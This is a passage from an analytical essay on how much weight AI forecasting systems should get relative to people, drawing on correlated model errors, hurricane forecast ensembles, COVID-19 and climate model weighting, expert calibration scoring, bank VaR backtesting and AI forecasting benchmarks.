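The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes a different argument, which does not require ordinary people to be good at solving problems or predicting outcomes. In *The epistemology of democracy* (2006), she treats democracy as a way to pool information that is spread across society. People in different positions know different things about public problems and how policies work. Free discussion, dissent and accountability help a society collect this information and correct its mistakes. Her case study is community forestry groups in South Asia, which learned less than they could have because they suppressed women's participation.

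A test of predictive accuracy can miss this kind of knowledge. Suppose a village council wants to close part of a forest, and an AI system predicts very accurately how many trees will survive. Nobody has asked it how much farther people will have to walk for firewood, and no data exist on this. The women who collect the firewood might do badly on a test about tree survival, but they know the closure would mean a longer walk, which the test doesn't measure.

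It would help if the council interviewed the women and gave their answers to the system, which might then make the better decision if the information is complete. But the council has to know whom to ask and what to ask about, and the women need some way to object if it ignores their answers. Anderson's argument therefore supports giving affected people a voice and some power to force a response, but it doesn't establish that their votes should count equally on a question about tree survival.

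### Do several AI systems supply the diversity?

An institution that consults several AI systems gets the benefits of diversity only if the systems make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models often make the same ones. The study compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

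| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but using different companies was not enough to avoid the problem, because more accurate models had more similar errors even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared companies. Some agreement beyond random choice is expected, though, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Errors in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share mistakes.

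What matters most for a yes-or-no vote is how often two systems are wrong about the same question. Two systems that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions even if their errors are independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured agreement beyond chance:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

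A score of 0 means the systems agree as often as independent systems of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On two sets of difficult questions, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Both studies used models that are now well over a year old, so an institution would need to test its own systems on the kinds of cases it handles.

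The effect on voting weights can be large. Suppose two systems are each right 90% of the time but agree on 94% of yes-or-no questions, which gives a similarity score of 0.67. They are then both right on 87% of questions and both wrong on 7%. When they agree, the odds that they are right are 87 to 7, which gives them a combined log-odds weight of 2.52. One system alone has a weight of 2.20, so the second adds only 0.32. A person who is right 60% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the first system's, would add 0.41.

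Ten copies of one model that always give the same answer should share a single weight of 2.20. If a panel treated them as independent, it would multiply the odds by nine ten times and put the odds that their answer was right at about 3.5 billion to 1. The true odds are 9 to 1, because if one copy is wrong, they all are. If each copy had a full weight, it would also take 55 unanimous people, each right 60% of the time, to overrule the model, when six should be enough. Copies may vary a little because of random sampling or differences in their prompts. Combining their answers reduces that variation but doesn't remove the mistakes they share.

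Adding weaker systems for variety can also make a group perform worse. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of all the bots did worse than a team of the top ten.

Shared mistakes can even distort the track record. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company.

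### When every institution uses the same system

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many institutions rely on the same system. Suppose 100 agencies face the same yes-or-no question, and each uses a system that is right 90% of the time. On average, ten agencies will be wrong, whether they share one system or use 100 independent ones. But if they share a system, all 100 will be wrong together one time in ten, whereas with independent systems most of them would almost never be wrong at once. No agency can see this difference in its own accuracy figures, so each could reasonably choose the most accurate system available and still contribute to the problem.

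The people an algorithm rejects may then have nowhere else to go. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The 20% is not a measure of error, because some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and accurate recruiters would agree about them. Kim and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which monoculture helps applicants on average, because those who receive offers have more firms to choose from.

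### How large a gap defeats diversity?

Suppose an AI system's forecasts are typically off by 5 and a human group's forecasts by 10. Neither leans high or low, and their errors are uncorrelated. A simple average of the two forecasts would typically be off by about 5.6, which is worse than the system alone. The best weighted average gives the group a fifth of the weight and is typically off by about 4.5. Diversity can therefore justify giving less accurate people some weight, even when it doesn't justify equal weight.

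If the errors are correlated, giving the people some weight helps only when the correlation is below the ratio of the system's typical error to theirs, which is 0.5 in this example. If the system were typically off by only 1, that limit would fall to 0.1, and even people whose errors were uncorrelated with the system's would reduce the typical error by just half a percent. Diversity would still improve the forecast, but by too little to justify giving the people much influence over it.

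A large accuracy gap matters less when people are proposing solutions. In Hong and Page's model, a weak member does no harm because the group keeps only improvements. An institution could let anyone suggest an option or point out a problem, even if an AI system is better than all of its members at comparing the options. But the group must be able to recognize an improvement, and in politics people often disagree about what counts as one.

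Diversity adds nothing if one member can examine every option and identify the best. Thompson pointed out that a program that checked all 2,000 solutions would do at least as well as any team in the simulation. An AI system might come close to this when designing an engine or a train timetable, because engineers can specify the goal and calculate how well each design meets it. It is much less likely to do so when deciding on a forest closure whose costs nobody has recorded.

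## Does weighting by past record work where institutions already do it?

Weather services, epidemiologists, bank supervisors and safety engineers already score models or experts and let the scores affect how much each one counts. Weighting by record has helped most where one source was clearly better than the rest and stayed better. Elsewhere, a simple average has often done as well.

### How the National Hurricane Center combines models

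Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts the path and strength of each tropical cyclone over the next five days. After the season, its staff compare the forecasts with the "best track", their reconstruction of what each storm did. Track error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, and intensity error is the difference between the predicted and actual maximum wind speeds. In *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) scored the models and the official forecast on the same set of cases, so missing forecasts for difficult storms could not give any model an advantage.

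Some seasons are easier to predict than others. The NHC therefore also calculates skill, the percentage improvement over a simple baseline model that uses only past storm behavior and the storm's recent motion:

$$\text{skill}=100\times\frac{\text{baseline error}-\text{forecast error}}{\text{baseline error}}$$

In 2025 the official two-day forecasts for the Atlantic were off by an average of 53.4 nautical miles, 72% less than the baseline's 190.6.

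The NHC combines models in two main ways. A simple consensus averages several models' forecasts equally. A corrected consensus weights the models unequally and tries to remove their biases, such as a tendency to place storms too far west. The NHC's own corrected consensus, HCCA, fits its weights to earlier forecasts (Simon, Penny and colleagues, 2018, *A Description of the Real-Time HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA)*). The method can go wrong if a model changes between seasons, because its new errors may not resemble its old ones.

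In the Atlantic in 2025, HCCA was more accurate than the simple consensus at every forecast range. Its average error three days ahead was 87.4 nautical miles, compared with 98.8 for the simple consensus. But over the 2023 to 2025 seasons, the simple consensus was slightly better at the longer ranges.

Neither consensus is binding. The hurricane specialist who writes the official forecast can follow the models, blend them differently or depart from them all. In 2025 this discretion seemed to help, since the official Atlantic track forecasts were more accurate than HCCA at every range up to four days. Some of that lead may have come from a new model that the specialists could see but the consensus did not yet include.

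### A model that beats the forecasters

The new model, from Google DeepMind, learned from past weather data instead of solving the equations of atmospheric physics. The table gives average track errors for 2025 in nautical miles.

| Forecast | Atlantic, 1 day | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's model | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
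| Official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| Corrected consensus (HCCA) | 31.3 | 87.4 | 162.4 | 57.3 | 121.3 |
| Simple consensus | 36.2 | 98.8 | 189.7 | 64.7 | 128.3 |

DeepMind's three-day forecasts for the Atlantic had 18% less error than the official forecasts. But this record covered only 103 forecasts of about a dozen storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors. The model's intensity forecasts were roughly as accurate as the official ones in the Atlantic and less accurate in the eastern Pacific.

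For 2026 the National Hurricane Center (NHC) formally included DeepMind's model in its averages. *NHC Track and Intensity Models* lists it as a member of both HCCA and the main simple track consensus. The simple consensus weights its six members equally, so when all of them are available DeepMind's model gets a sixth of the weight however accurate it is, while HCCA can give it more.

The model then extended its lead. Its track errors were as much as 30% below the official forecast's at five days, according to preliminary figures through September 6 reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). HCCA was the best guide to intensity. In October, the physics-based models forecast a track farther west for Hurricane Isaias than the AI models did. The specialists leaned toward DeepMind's model and HCCA because these had been the year's best track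 aids, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026). Isaias came ashore at Destin, Florida. The main European and American physics-based systems had forecast landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late, as Lowry (2026) reported in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*.

On these figures, the specialists could have reduced their average track error by copying DeepMind's model. But individual models can change their predictions wildly from one run to the next, as Dan Brown, the NHC's operations chief, pointed out in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest errors overall, but its predicted track jumped around while the official one moved steadily east. According to Local 10, the NHC knowingly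 gives up some accuracy for consistency, because officials planning an evacuation need a forecast that doesn't change direction every six hours.

Any group of experts could use an argument like this to protect its own role, but the NHC at least measures what it claims to add. From 2023 to 2025, its Atlantic forecasts were about as accurate as the simple consensus and changed less between updates. A 30% gap in accuracy is a lot to give up for steadier forecasts, though, and neither measure shows how much an evacuation planner should be willing to lose.

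The NHC's public advice has also lagged behind its data. In its list of models, updated in June 2026, the NHC still tells readers that official forecasts have smaller average errors than any individual model. In 2025, this was untrue of track forecasts at most ranges.

A better reason to keep the other models is that physics-based and AI models make different types of error, as the NHC's science officer explained in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. Another is that skill on one target doesn't guarantee skill on another. The European weather centre's AI model predicted tracks well in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than guesses based on past averages. A single accuracy score would have given it far too much influence over intensity forecasts or too little over tracks. The NHC's director told Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is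 transforming hurricane forecasts*, that DeepMind's model predicted Isaias's path best but the NHC's blended forecast was better on the storm's strength.

### Why simple averages are hard to beat

Weights fitted to past performance should in theory beat equal weights, but in practice they often don't. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson called this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, after comparing ways to combine forecasts of economic growth in seven countries. In *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2009), Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis proposed that this happens because estimating the weights introduces errors, which can reduce accuracy more than the right weights would improve it.

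Two forecasters are enough to show how this happens. Suppose their errors average zero and are uncorrelated, with variances *a* and *b*. If the first forecaster gets weight *w* and the second gets 1−*w*, the expected squared error of the combination is

$$w^2a+(1-w)^2b=\frac{ab}{a+b}+(a+b)(w-w^*)^2,\qquad w^*=\frac{b}{a+b}$$

Here *w*\* is the best weight for the first forecaster, and the last term is the error added by using a different weight. Equal weights are a fixed distance from *w*\*, but the distance for fitted weights depends on luck in the track record, so fitted weights are better only if their typical distance is smaller.

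Suppose one forecaster is typically off by 10 and another by 12. The best weighting gives the first forecaster 59% and has an expected squared error of 59.0, only 3% lower than the 61.0 from equal weights. Weights fitted to fewer than about 30 past forecasts would do worse on average than equal ones. But for the AI system and the human group in the previous section, whose typical errors were 5 and 10, the best weights cut the squared error by more than a third, so a handful of past cases is enough to make fitted weights worthwhile.

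A short record can justify unequal weights only when the gap in accuracy is large. Real cases are usually harder than this one because institutions often have many sources to weight at once, and the best source last year may not be the best this year. A common compromise is to fit the weights and then move them partway back toward equality.

### Forecasting COVID-19

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub gave researchers an unusually good chance to compare the two approaches. Each week, dozens of teams sent it forecasts of cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. The Hub combined these into an ensemble forecast, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published, but health officials didn't have to use it.

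The teams submitted ranges as well as single numbers, so the Hub used the weighted interval score. For one range, the score is its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. If a team gives an 80% range of 100 to 200 deaths and 150 people die, the score for that range is 100. If 230 die, the penalty is ten times the 30 deaths the range missed by, which brings the score to 400. This discourages teams from giving very wide ranges, or ranges so narrow that they often miss. The full score combines several ranges with the error of the middle estimate.

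Ray and colleagues (2023) tested several ways of combining the forecasts in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States*. Trained ensembles gave more weight to teams with better recent scores, while untrained ones weighted every team equally. They concluded that the equally weighted median was a good choice for public health officials. Some teams occasionally submitted forecasts that were badly out of line with the reported data, which can distort an average but has little effect on a median. The teams' relative performance also changed over time, so a good recent score did not reliably predict accuracy over the next few weeks. Trained weights could help when some teams had a stable record of doing well.

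Combining forecasts did not make them reliable when conditions changed quickly. In *Challenges of COVID-19 case forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez and colleagues (2024) found that ensembles outperformed other approaches. But as the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, the forecasts' 95% ranges contained the outcome less than half the time. Hospitals most needed forecasts in those weeks, and weighting the teams differently could not have added information that none of them had.

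### Weighting climate models before the outcome is known

Climate scientists have many models of the climate in 2100, but unlike hurricane forecasters, they can't wait for the outcome to score them. For years they commonly gave each model equal weight, a practice they call model democracy.

The climate scientist Reto Knutti questioned this in *The end of model democracy?* (2010). Some models reproduce the observed climate better than others. Many also share computer code, so an idea that several modeling centers have borrowed counts several times. Knutti and colleagues (2017) proposed a formula that deals with both problems in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*:

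$$w_i\propto\frac{e^{-D_i^2/\sigma_D^2}}{1+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{-S_{ij}^2/\sigma_S^2}}$$

*D* measures how far a model is from observations, and *S* measures how far it is from another model. The numerator shrinks as the model fits the observations less well, and the denominator grows as more models resemble it. If two models are identical and unlike all the others, the denominator is 2 for each, so together they get the weight of one model. The copies of an AI model in the previous section call for the same correction. Researchers still have to choose which observations to use and set the two σ values, which control how strongly the formula penalizes poor fit and similarity.

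Those choices matter because nobody can check the result against the future climate. Researchers can treat one model's output as the real future and test whether the weights help the other models predict it, but this assumes that reality behaves like one of the models. Weigel and colleagues (2010) warned in *Risks of Model Weighting in Multimodel Climate Projections* that inappropriate weights could lose more information than the best weights would gain, especially where natural variability is large.

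The newest generation of models made equal weighting harder to defend because several of them had a climate sensitivity above 5°C. Climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) judged that the true figure was very likely between 2°C and 5°C. It drew on several lines of evidence, including records of past warming and the distant past, and did not simply average the models when it projected global temperatures. In *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence*, Brunner and colleagues (2020) found that weighting reduced projected warming by the end of the century from 4.1°C to 3.7°C in a scenario with very high emissions.

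Many other researchers kept averaging all the models, including those that warmed too fast. Hausfather and colleagues (2022) objected to this in *Climate simulations: recognize the 'hot model' problem*. They recommended screening out models whose warming was implausible, or studying what each model predicts at a given level of warming, such as 2°C, regardless of when it reaches that level. The second option is more interesting for a general theory of influence, because researchers can disregard a model's prediction of when the world will reach 2°C and still use its prediction of what would happen to rainfall at that point.

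### Scoring experts with test questions

Some decisions depend on events so rare that almost no track record exists, such as the failure of a reactor part or the eruption of a particular volcano. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for weighting experts in these cases, the classical model, which he described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). It creates a track record by asking the experts test questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't.

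For each quantity, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The true value should fall below the low value 5% of the time, above the high value 5% of the time, and in each of the two ranges between them 45% of the time. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert's answers would depart from this pattern at least as much as the actual expert's did. The information score measures how concentrated the expert's ranges are compared with a wide, uninformative range. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff.

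Suppose an expert answers 20 questions, and 2, 9, 8 and 1 of the true values fall in the four groups. That is close to the ideal of 1, 9, 9 and 1, so the calibration score is 0.83. If another expert has five in each group, half of the true values lie outside ranges that should contain 90% of them, and the score is about 0.00014. Even if the second expert's information score were three times as high, the first would get about 2,000 times as much weight. The cutoff would probably exclude the second expert. Under this method, experts therefore can't gain much influence by being confident unless their answers bear it out.

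*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weights with equal weights across 33 professional studies. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when the same questions both set and tested the weights, but that proves little. In a fairer test, which set the weights with 80% of the questions and scored the result on the rest, performance weights did better on calibration and information combined in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in a thousand tries.

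However, the advantage came from narrower ranges, not better calibration. In the fairer test, the performance-weighted combinations scored only about 75% as high on calibration as the equal-weighted ones, but were about twice as informative. Whether this is an improvement depends on the decision. An engineer choosing between two designs may need the narrower range, while one deciding how high to build a sea wall might accept a wider range that is less likely to miss the true value. The client who commissioned the study can still choose which combination to use.

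### Charging banks for their models' mistakes

Bank supervisors make influence depend on accuracy in a different way. A bank may use its own risk model to help calculate how much capital it must hold against trading losses. If the model understates the risk too often, the bank has to hold more capital.

The test uses value at risk, the loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. A day with a larger loss is an exception. Under the Basel Framework, the international standard for bank regulation, supervisors count the exceptions over the most recent 12 months, about 250 trading days. They count them once using actual profits and losses and once using those the same portfolio would have made without any new trades, and take the higher number. It sets a multiplier that applies to the average of the model's recent risk estimates. These are the values in the version that took effect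 in January 2023:

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

Countries adopt the standard on their own schedules. The European Union has postponed this part until 2027, and the multipliers run from 3 to 4 where the older rule still applies. The newer version also tests each trading desk separately. A desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 1% level, or more than 30 at the 2.5% level, has to stop using the model to calculate its capital and use the regulators' standard formula instead.

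An accurate model should have 2.5 exceptions a year on average. If exceptions are independent, it has about an 11% probability of having five or more by chance. A model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should has a 44% probability of staying in the green zone. The graded amber zone is a sensible response to this uncertainty, because a bank whose model has one exception too many by chance must hold some extra capital but does not lose approval for the model. Supervisors can also disregard exceptions that don't reflect a fault in the model. The European Union specifically allowed this for the market turmoil of 2020 and 2021.

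The rule counts only one kind of mistake, so a bank whose model greatly overstates risk will have a spotless record. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, examined 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest banks and found two exceptions, where accurate models would have produced about 74. They attributed this partly to extreme caution and partly to the banks' underestimating how much diversification reduced their risk. Overstating risk is expensive for a bank, so the rule cannot be the only explanation, but it didn't correct the problem. The Brier score and the Hub's interval score would both have penalized forecasts this far off in either direction.

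The rule gives banks a reason to repair a model that understates risk, but we can't tell how much safer the rule has made them, because there is no comparable group of banks without it.

### Conditions for a useful record

Forecasting hurricane tracks is close to an ideal case for weighting by record. The NHC makes hundreds of forecasts in a season and learns within five days how each one turned out. Everyone agrees on the target, which is the storm's position. State and local officials make the value judgments separately, when they decide whether the danger justifies the cost and disruption of evacuating people who may turn out to have been safe.

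In each of the other cases, a condition is missing. Cooke's method uses test questions to make up for rare outcomes, which works only if skill on the test carries over to the real question. Climate scientists can't wait for feedback, so they use past observations, but they disagree about which ones matter. The COVID-19 teams had frequent outcomes and quick feedback, but their relative performance was too unstable for their records to be much use. Frequent scoring therefore helps only if relative performance stays roughly the same.

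That is a particular problem for AI systems. A board that received one scorable forecast each quarter would need more than seven years to collect 30 outcomes, the number at which fitted weights began to help in the example with two similar forecasters. The weather AI models that Lowry described to Meszaros are updated within months or even weeks. If the board's system changed that often, a usable record would mostly describe versions the board no longer used.

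## How well can the accuracy of an AI system be measured?

Forecasting tournaments collect outcomes much faster than a company board could, because they ask many forecasters hundreds of questions at once. In these tournaments, the best AI systems now predict ordinary events over the next few months about as well as the best people do. How much influence this skill justifies depends on whether it carries over to the questions an institution has to decide.

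### Parity on ForecastBench

Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) created ForecastBench, a test that asks only about future events, so no system can have learned the answers in training. Half of the questions in each round are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The rest are market questions, which come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. The human benchmark is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, who have some of the best records in forecasting tournaments.

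Several AI systems have probably caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These results can't prove equality, because a test of this size could easily miss a small difference.

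Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute that runs the test thinks these questions are in some ways a better test of judgment, because dataset questions reward looking up past figures. On dataset questions alone, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters in early results.

The superforecasters had made their forecasts two years earlier, in July 2024. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected that the AI systems had kept improving while the human benchmark had not been updated. It added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and revised their forecasts little, although they do better in teams. The institute had already acknowledged that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

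Because the people and the machines answered different questions, ForecastBench has to adjust for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from the forecaster's squared error. In the reconstruction of the results in *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), the superforecasters' Brier score on the 57 market questions that have resolved was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.017. Cassi's is better, at −0.022, but its 95% confidence interval, about −0.040 to −0.006, includes the superforecasters' score.

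ForecastBench publishes these results on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed. Everyone's index fell because the pool of questions had become harder. An institution with a pass mark of 78 would have accepted the superforecasters in April but not in August.

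### Skill or a copied price?

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so Dominus tested whether they did better than the market. Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would have counted as significantly better than the market if Dominus had tested it alone.

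The test compares forecasts with the market price on the day they were due. Dominus describes it as a comparison with the price the forecasters were shown, but the later price had ten more days of news behind it and was slightly more accurate. This makes the test stricter, and someone who copied the price in the prompt would count as worse than the market. About a quarter of leaderboard entries scored better than copying that price would have.

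Much of the accuracy on market questions still comes from the market price. The institute's own baseline models, which lack the research tools of the top entries, scored 68.1 on the index when they were given the price and 51.5 when they weren't. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. This matters to a ministry because most of the questions it faces have no market price. The top systems may do much better than the baseline models without a price, but their scores on market questions can't show how much better.

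It is sensible for an AI system to rely on a good market price, but its forecast then adds little for anyone who already has that price. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system predicted the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions about as well as the market did. The system's explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market data. A committee that gave weight to both the market and this system would count much of the same evidence twice.

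### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs a separate series of tournaments in which AI bots can't see the forecasts of the professionals they compete with. It picks a team of the ten best bots by their scores on other questions, so that the lucky guesses that earn a bot its place don't also raise the team's score. It then compares the team's median forecast with that of ten professionals. On yes-or-no questions, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability they gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

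| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Approximate shortfall in probability | Professionals significantly better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 18% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% | No |

The scores come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The p-value for the summer gap was 0.935, which gives almost no reason to think either team was better. The change since spring was not significant either (p = 0.784). But the tournaments are small enough that they could miss a modest difference, and the 95% confidence interval in spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Individual professionals still took the top four places in summer and six of the top ten.

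In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so it typically gave the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the professionals did. An institution that weighted every available AI system equally would have lost most of the progress the best bots had made since 2025.

### Forecasting what a policy would do

Most tournament questions are about what will happen, but a government choosing a policy needs to know what would happen under each option. That requires conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if a particular event occurs or policy is adopted. Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a government about the effect of its policy.

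Suppose a government is considering a fuel subsidy and wants to know how it would affect the risk of a recession. Governments are more likely to subsidize fuel after a jump in oil prices, and such a jump also makes a recession more likely.

| | Oil prices jump (30% likely) | They don't (70% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government adopts the subsidy | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of recession with the subsidy | 45% | 8% |
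| Risk of recession without it | 50% | 10% |

The subsidy reduces the risk in both columns. But if someone asks how likely a recession is *if* the government adopts the subsidy, the correct answer is 37%, compared with 13% if it doesn't. The first figure is higher because a government that adopts the subsidy is probably facing a jump in oil prices. To find the effect of the policy, the forecaster has to keep the chance of a jump the same in both cases:

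$$P(\text{recession}\mid\text{do(subsidy)})=\sum_z P(\text{recession}\mid\text{subsidy},z)\,P(z)$$

Here *z* is whether oil prices jump, and "do" means the government adopts the subsidy regardless of oil prices. The risk is then 19% with the subsidy and 22% without it. A forecaster who answered 37% with the subsidy and 13% without it would be perfectly calibrated, but a minister who treated the difference as the subsidy's effect would reject a helpful policy.

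In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports asking researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute how well AI handles conditional questions. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The researchers expected gradual improvement, and thought AI was still worse at them than the top superforecasters. They would not guess how it compared with the average smart person, but expected a better measure within months.

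One way to make a causal forecast is to ask for a separate forecast under every combination of background conditions and then combine them, as in the subsidy example. Ten yes-or-no conditions would require 1,024 forecasts for each option, which is impractical for people but feasible for AI. The answer could still be wrong if the forecaster omitted an important condition. Alexander knew of no studies of how well this method works.

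Forecasts of a policy's effects are hard to test because a government can't both adopt the policy and not adopt it. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game that can be reloaded from a saved point and replayed with one change. In a small pilot, telling Claude Opus 4.5 that a civilization had become a republic made its forecasts much worse. Adding a condition that changed nothing had almost no effect, so the model seems to have had trouble with the consequences of the change, not with the conditional wording. The model is now about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

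Tests on real policies have to estimate what would have happened without those policies. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) used 40 policies whose effects appear in peer-reviewed studies and found that language models' performance depended on how intuitive the effect was. This is a serious limitation, because governments most need help with policies whose effects are not obvious. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) asked language models and 12 people to predict the effects of policies on Weibo Annotations, a Chinese crowdsourced fact-checking system. Its 40 questions covered only five policy events, so they amount to far fewer than 40 independent tests.

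### Rare and distant events

Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of flooding each year, and an AI system always puts the chance at zero. Over 50 independent years of forecasts, there is a 61% chance that no flood happens, which would give the system a perfect Brier score and rank it above a forecaster who correctly said 1% each year. We would need roughly 400 independent forecasts to expect a clear difference in score between that forecaster and one who said 3%, although an engineer who believed 3% would expect three times as much flood damage as one who believed 1%.

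Distant events are even harder to score. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking two AI systems for the probability that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. One gave 7% and the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three may have made the same mistake, and nobody can check until 2040.

We can at least check now whether a system's forecasts are consistent with one another, which is necessary but not sufficient for them all to be right. Suppose a system gives a 60% chance that a treaty will pass and a 50% chance that it won't. If it had to bet at those odds, someone could charge it 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the treaty passes and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. The seller would pay out $1 either way and keep 10 cents. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Andrews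 and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the largest guaranteed profit available from models' forecasts about stock returns. They found substantial inconsistency, and irrelevant details in the question could make it ten times worse.

### The forecasters who underestimated AI

Forecasters with excellent general records have done badly at predicting AI progress. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one in September (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*), although formal validation could take several years.

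A single surprise is weak evidence against a 5% forecast, but there were many other surprises in the same direction. Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion by July. The statistician Nate Silver said in 2025 that AI would need another 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?*.

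These mistakes are not independent, because underestimating the pace of AI research would explain most of them. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP. Still, Todd found that AI experts underestimated progress less than superforecasters did. An institution that weighted people by their general forecasting records would have given more influence to the superforecasters, who were less accurate on this subject.

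### When nobody sees the outcome

A court that tests a model for bail decisions can check whether released defendants came back for trial, but not whether detained defendants would have. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Because of it, a model can have a perfect record that is weak evidence of how it would perform with more power.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. Judges release the 60 whose families came to court, and 12 of them miss their trials. A model that sees only the files predicts that 20% will miss trial, which is correct for the 60 released defendants, the only ones the court can check. But suppose half of the 40 detained defendants would also have missed trial. If the court let the model decide and it released all 100, 32 would miss trial instead of the 20 it predicted.

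The court could not have discovered the problem from its records alone. Of 100 defendants, 12 missed trial and 40 have unknown outcomes, so the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 52%. Researchers can narrow this range if similar defendants come before judges who differ in strictness. The court could also release some defendants at random, but that would put the public at risk to improve the data. The known outcomes may also be biased, for example if the court counts new arrests and the police patrol some areas more than others.

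A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. If a government never adopts a fuel subsidy, nobody can score a forecast of what the subsidy would do. A system's record on policy therefore covers only the policies that governments chose, possibly because they expected those policies to work.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

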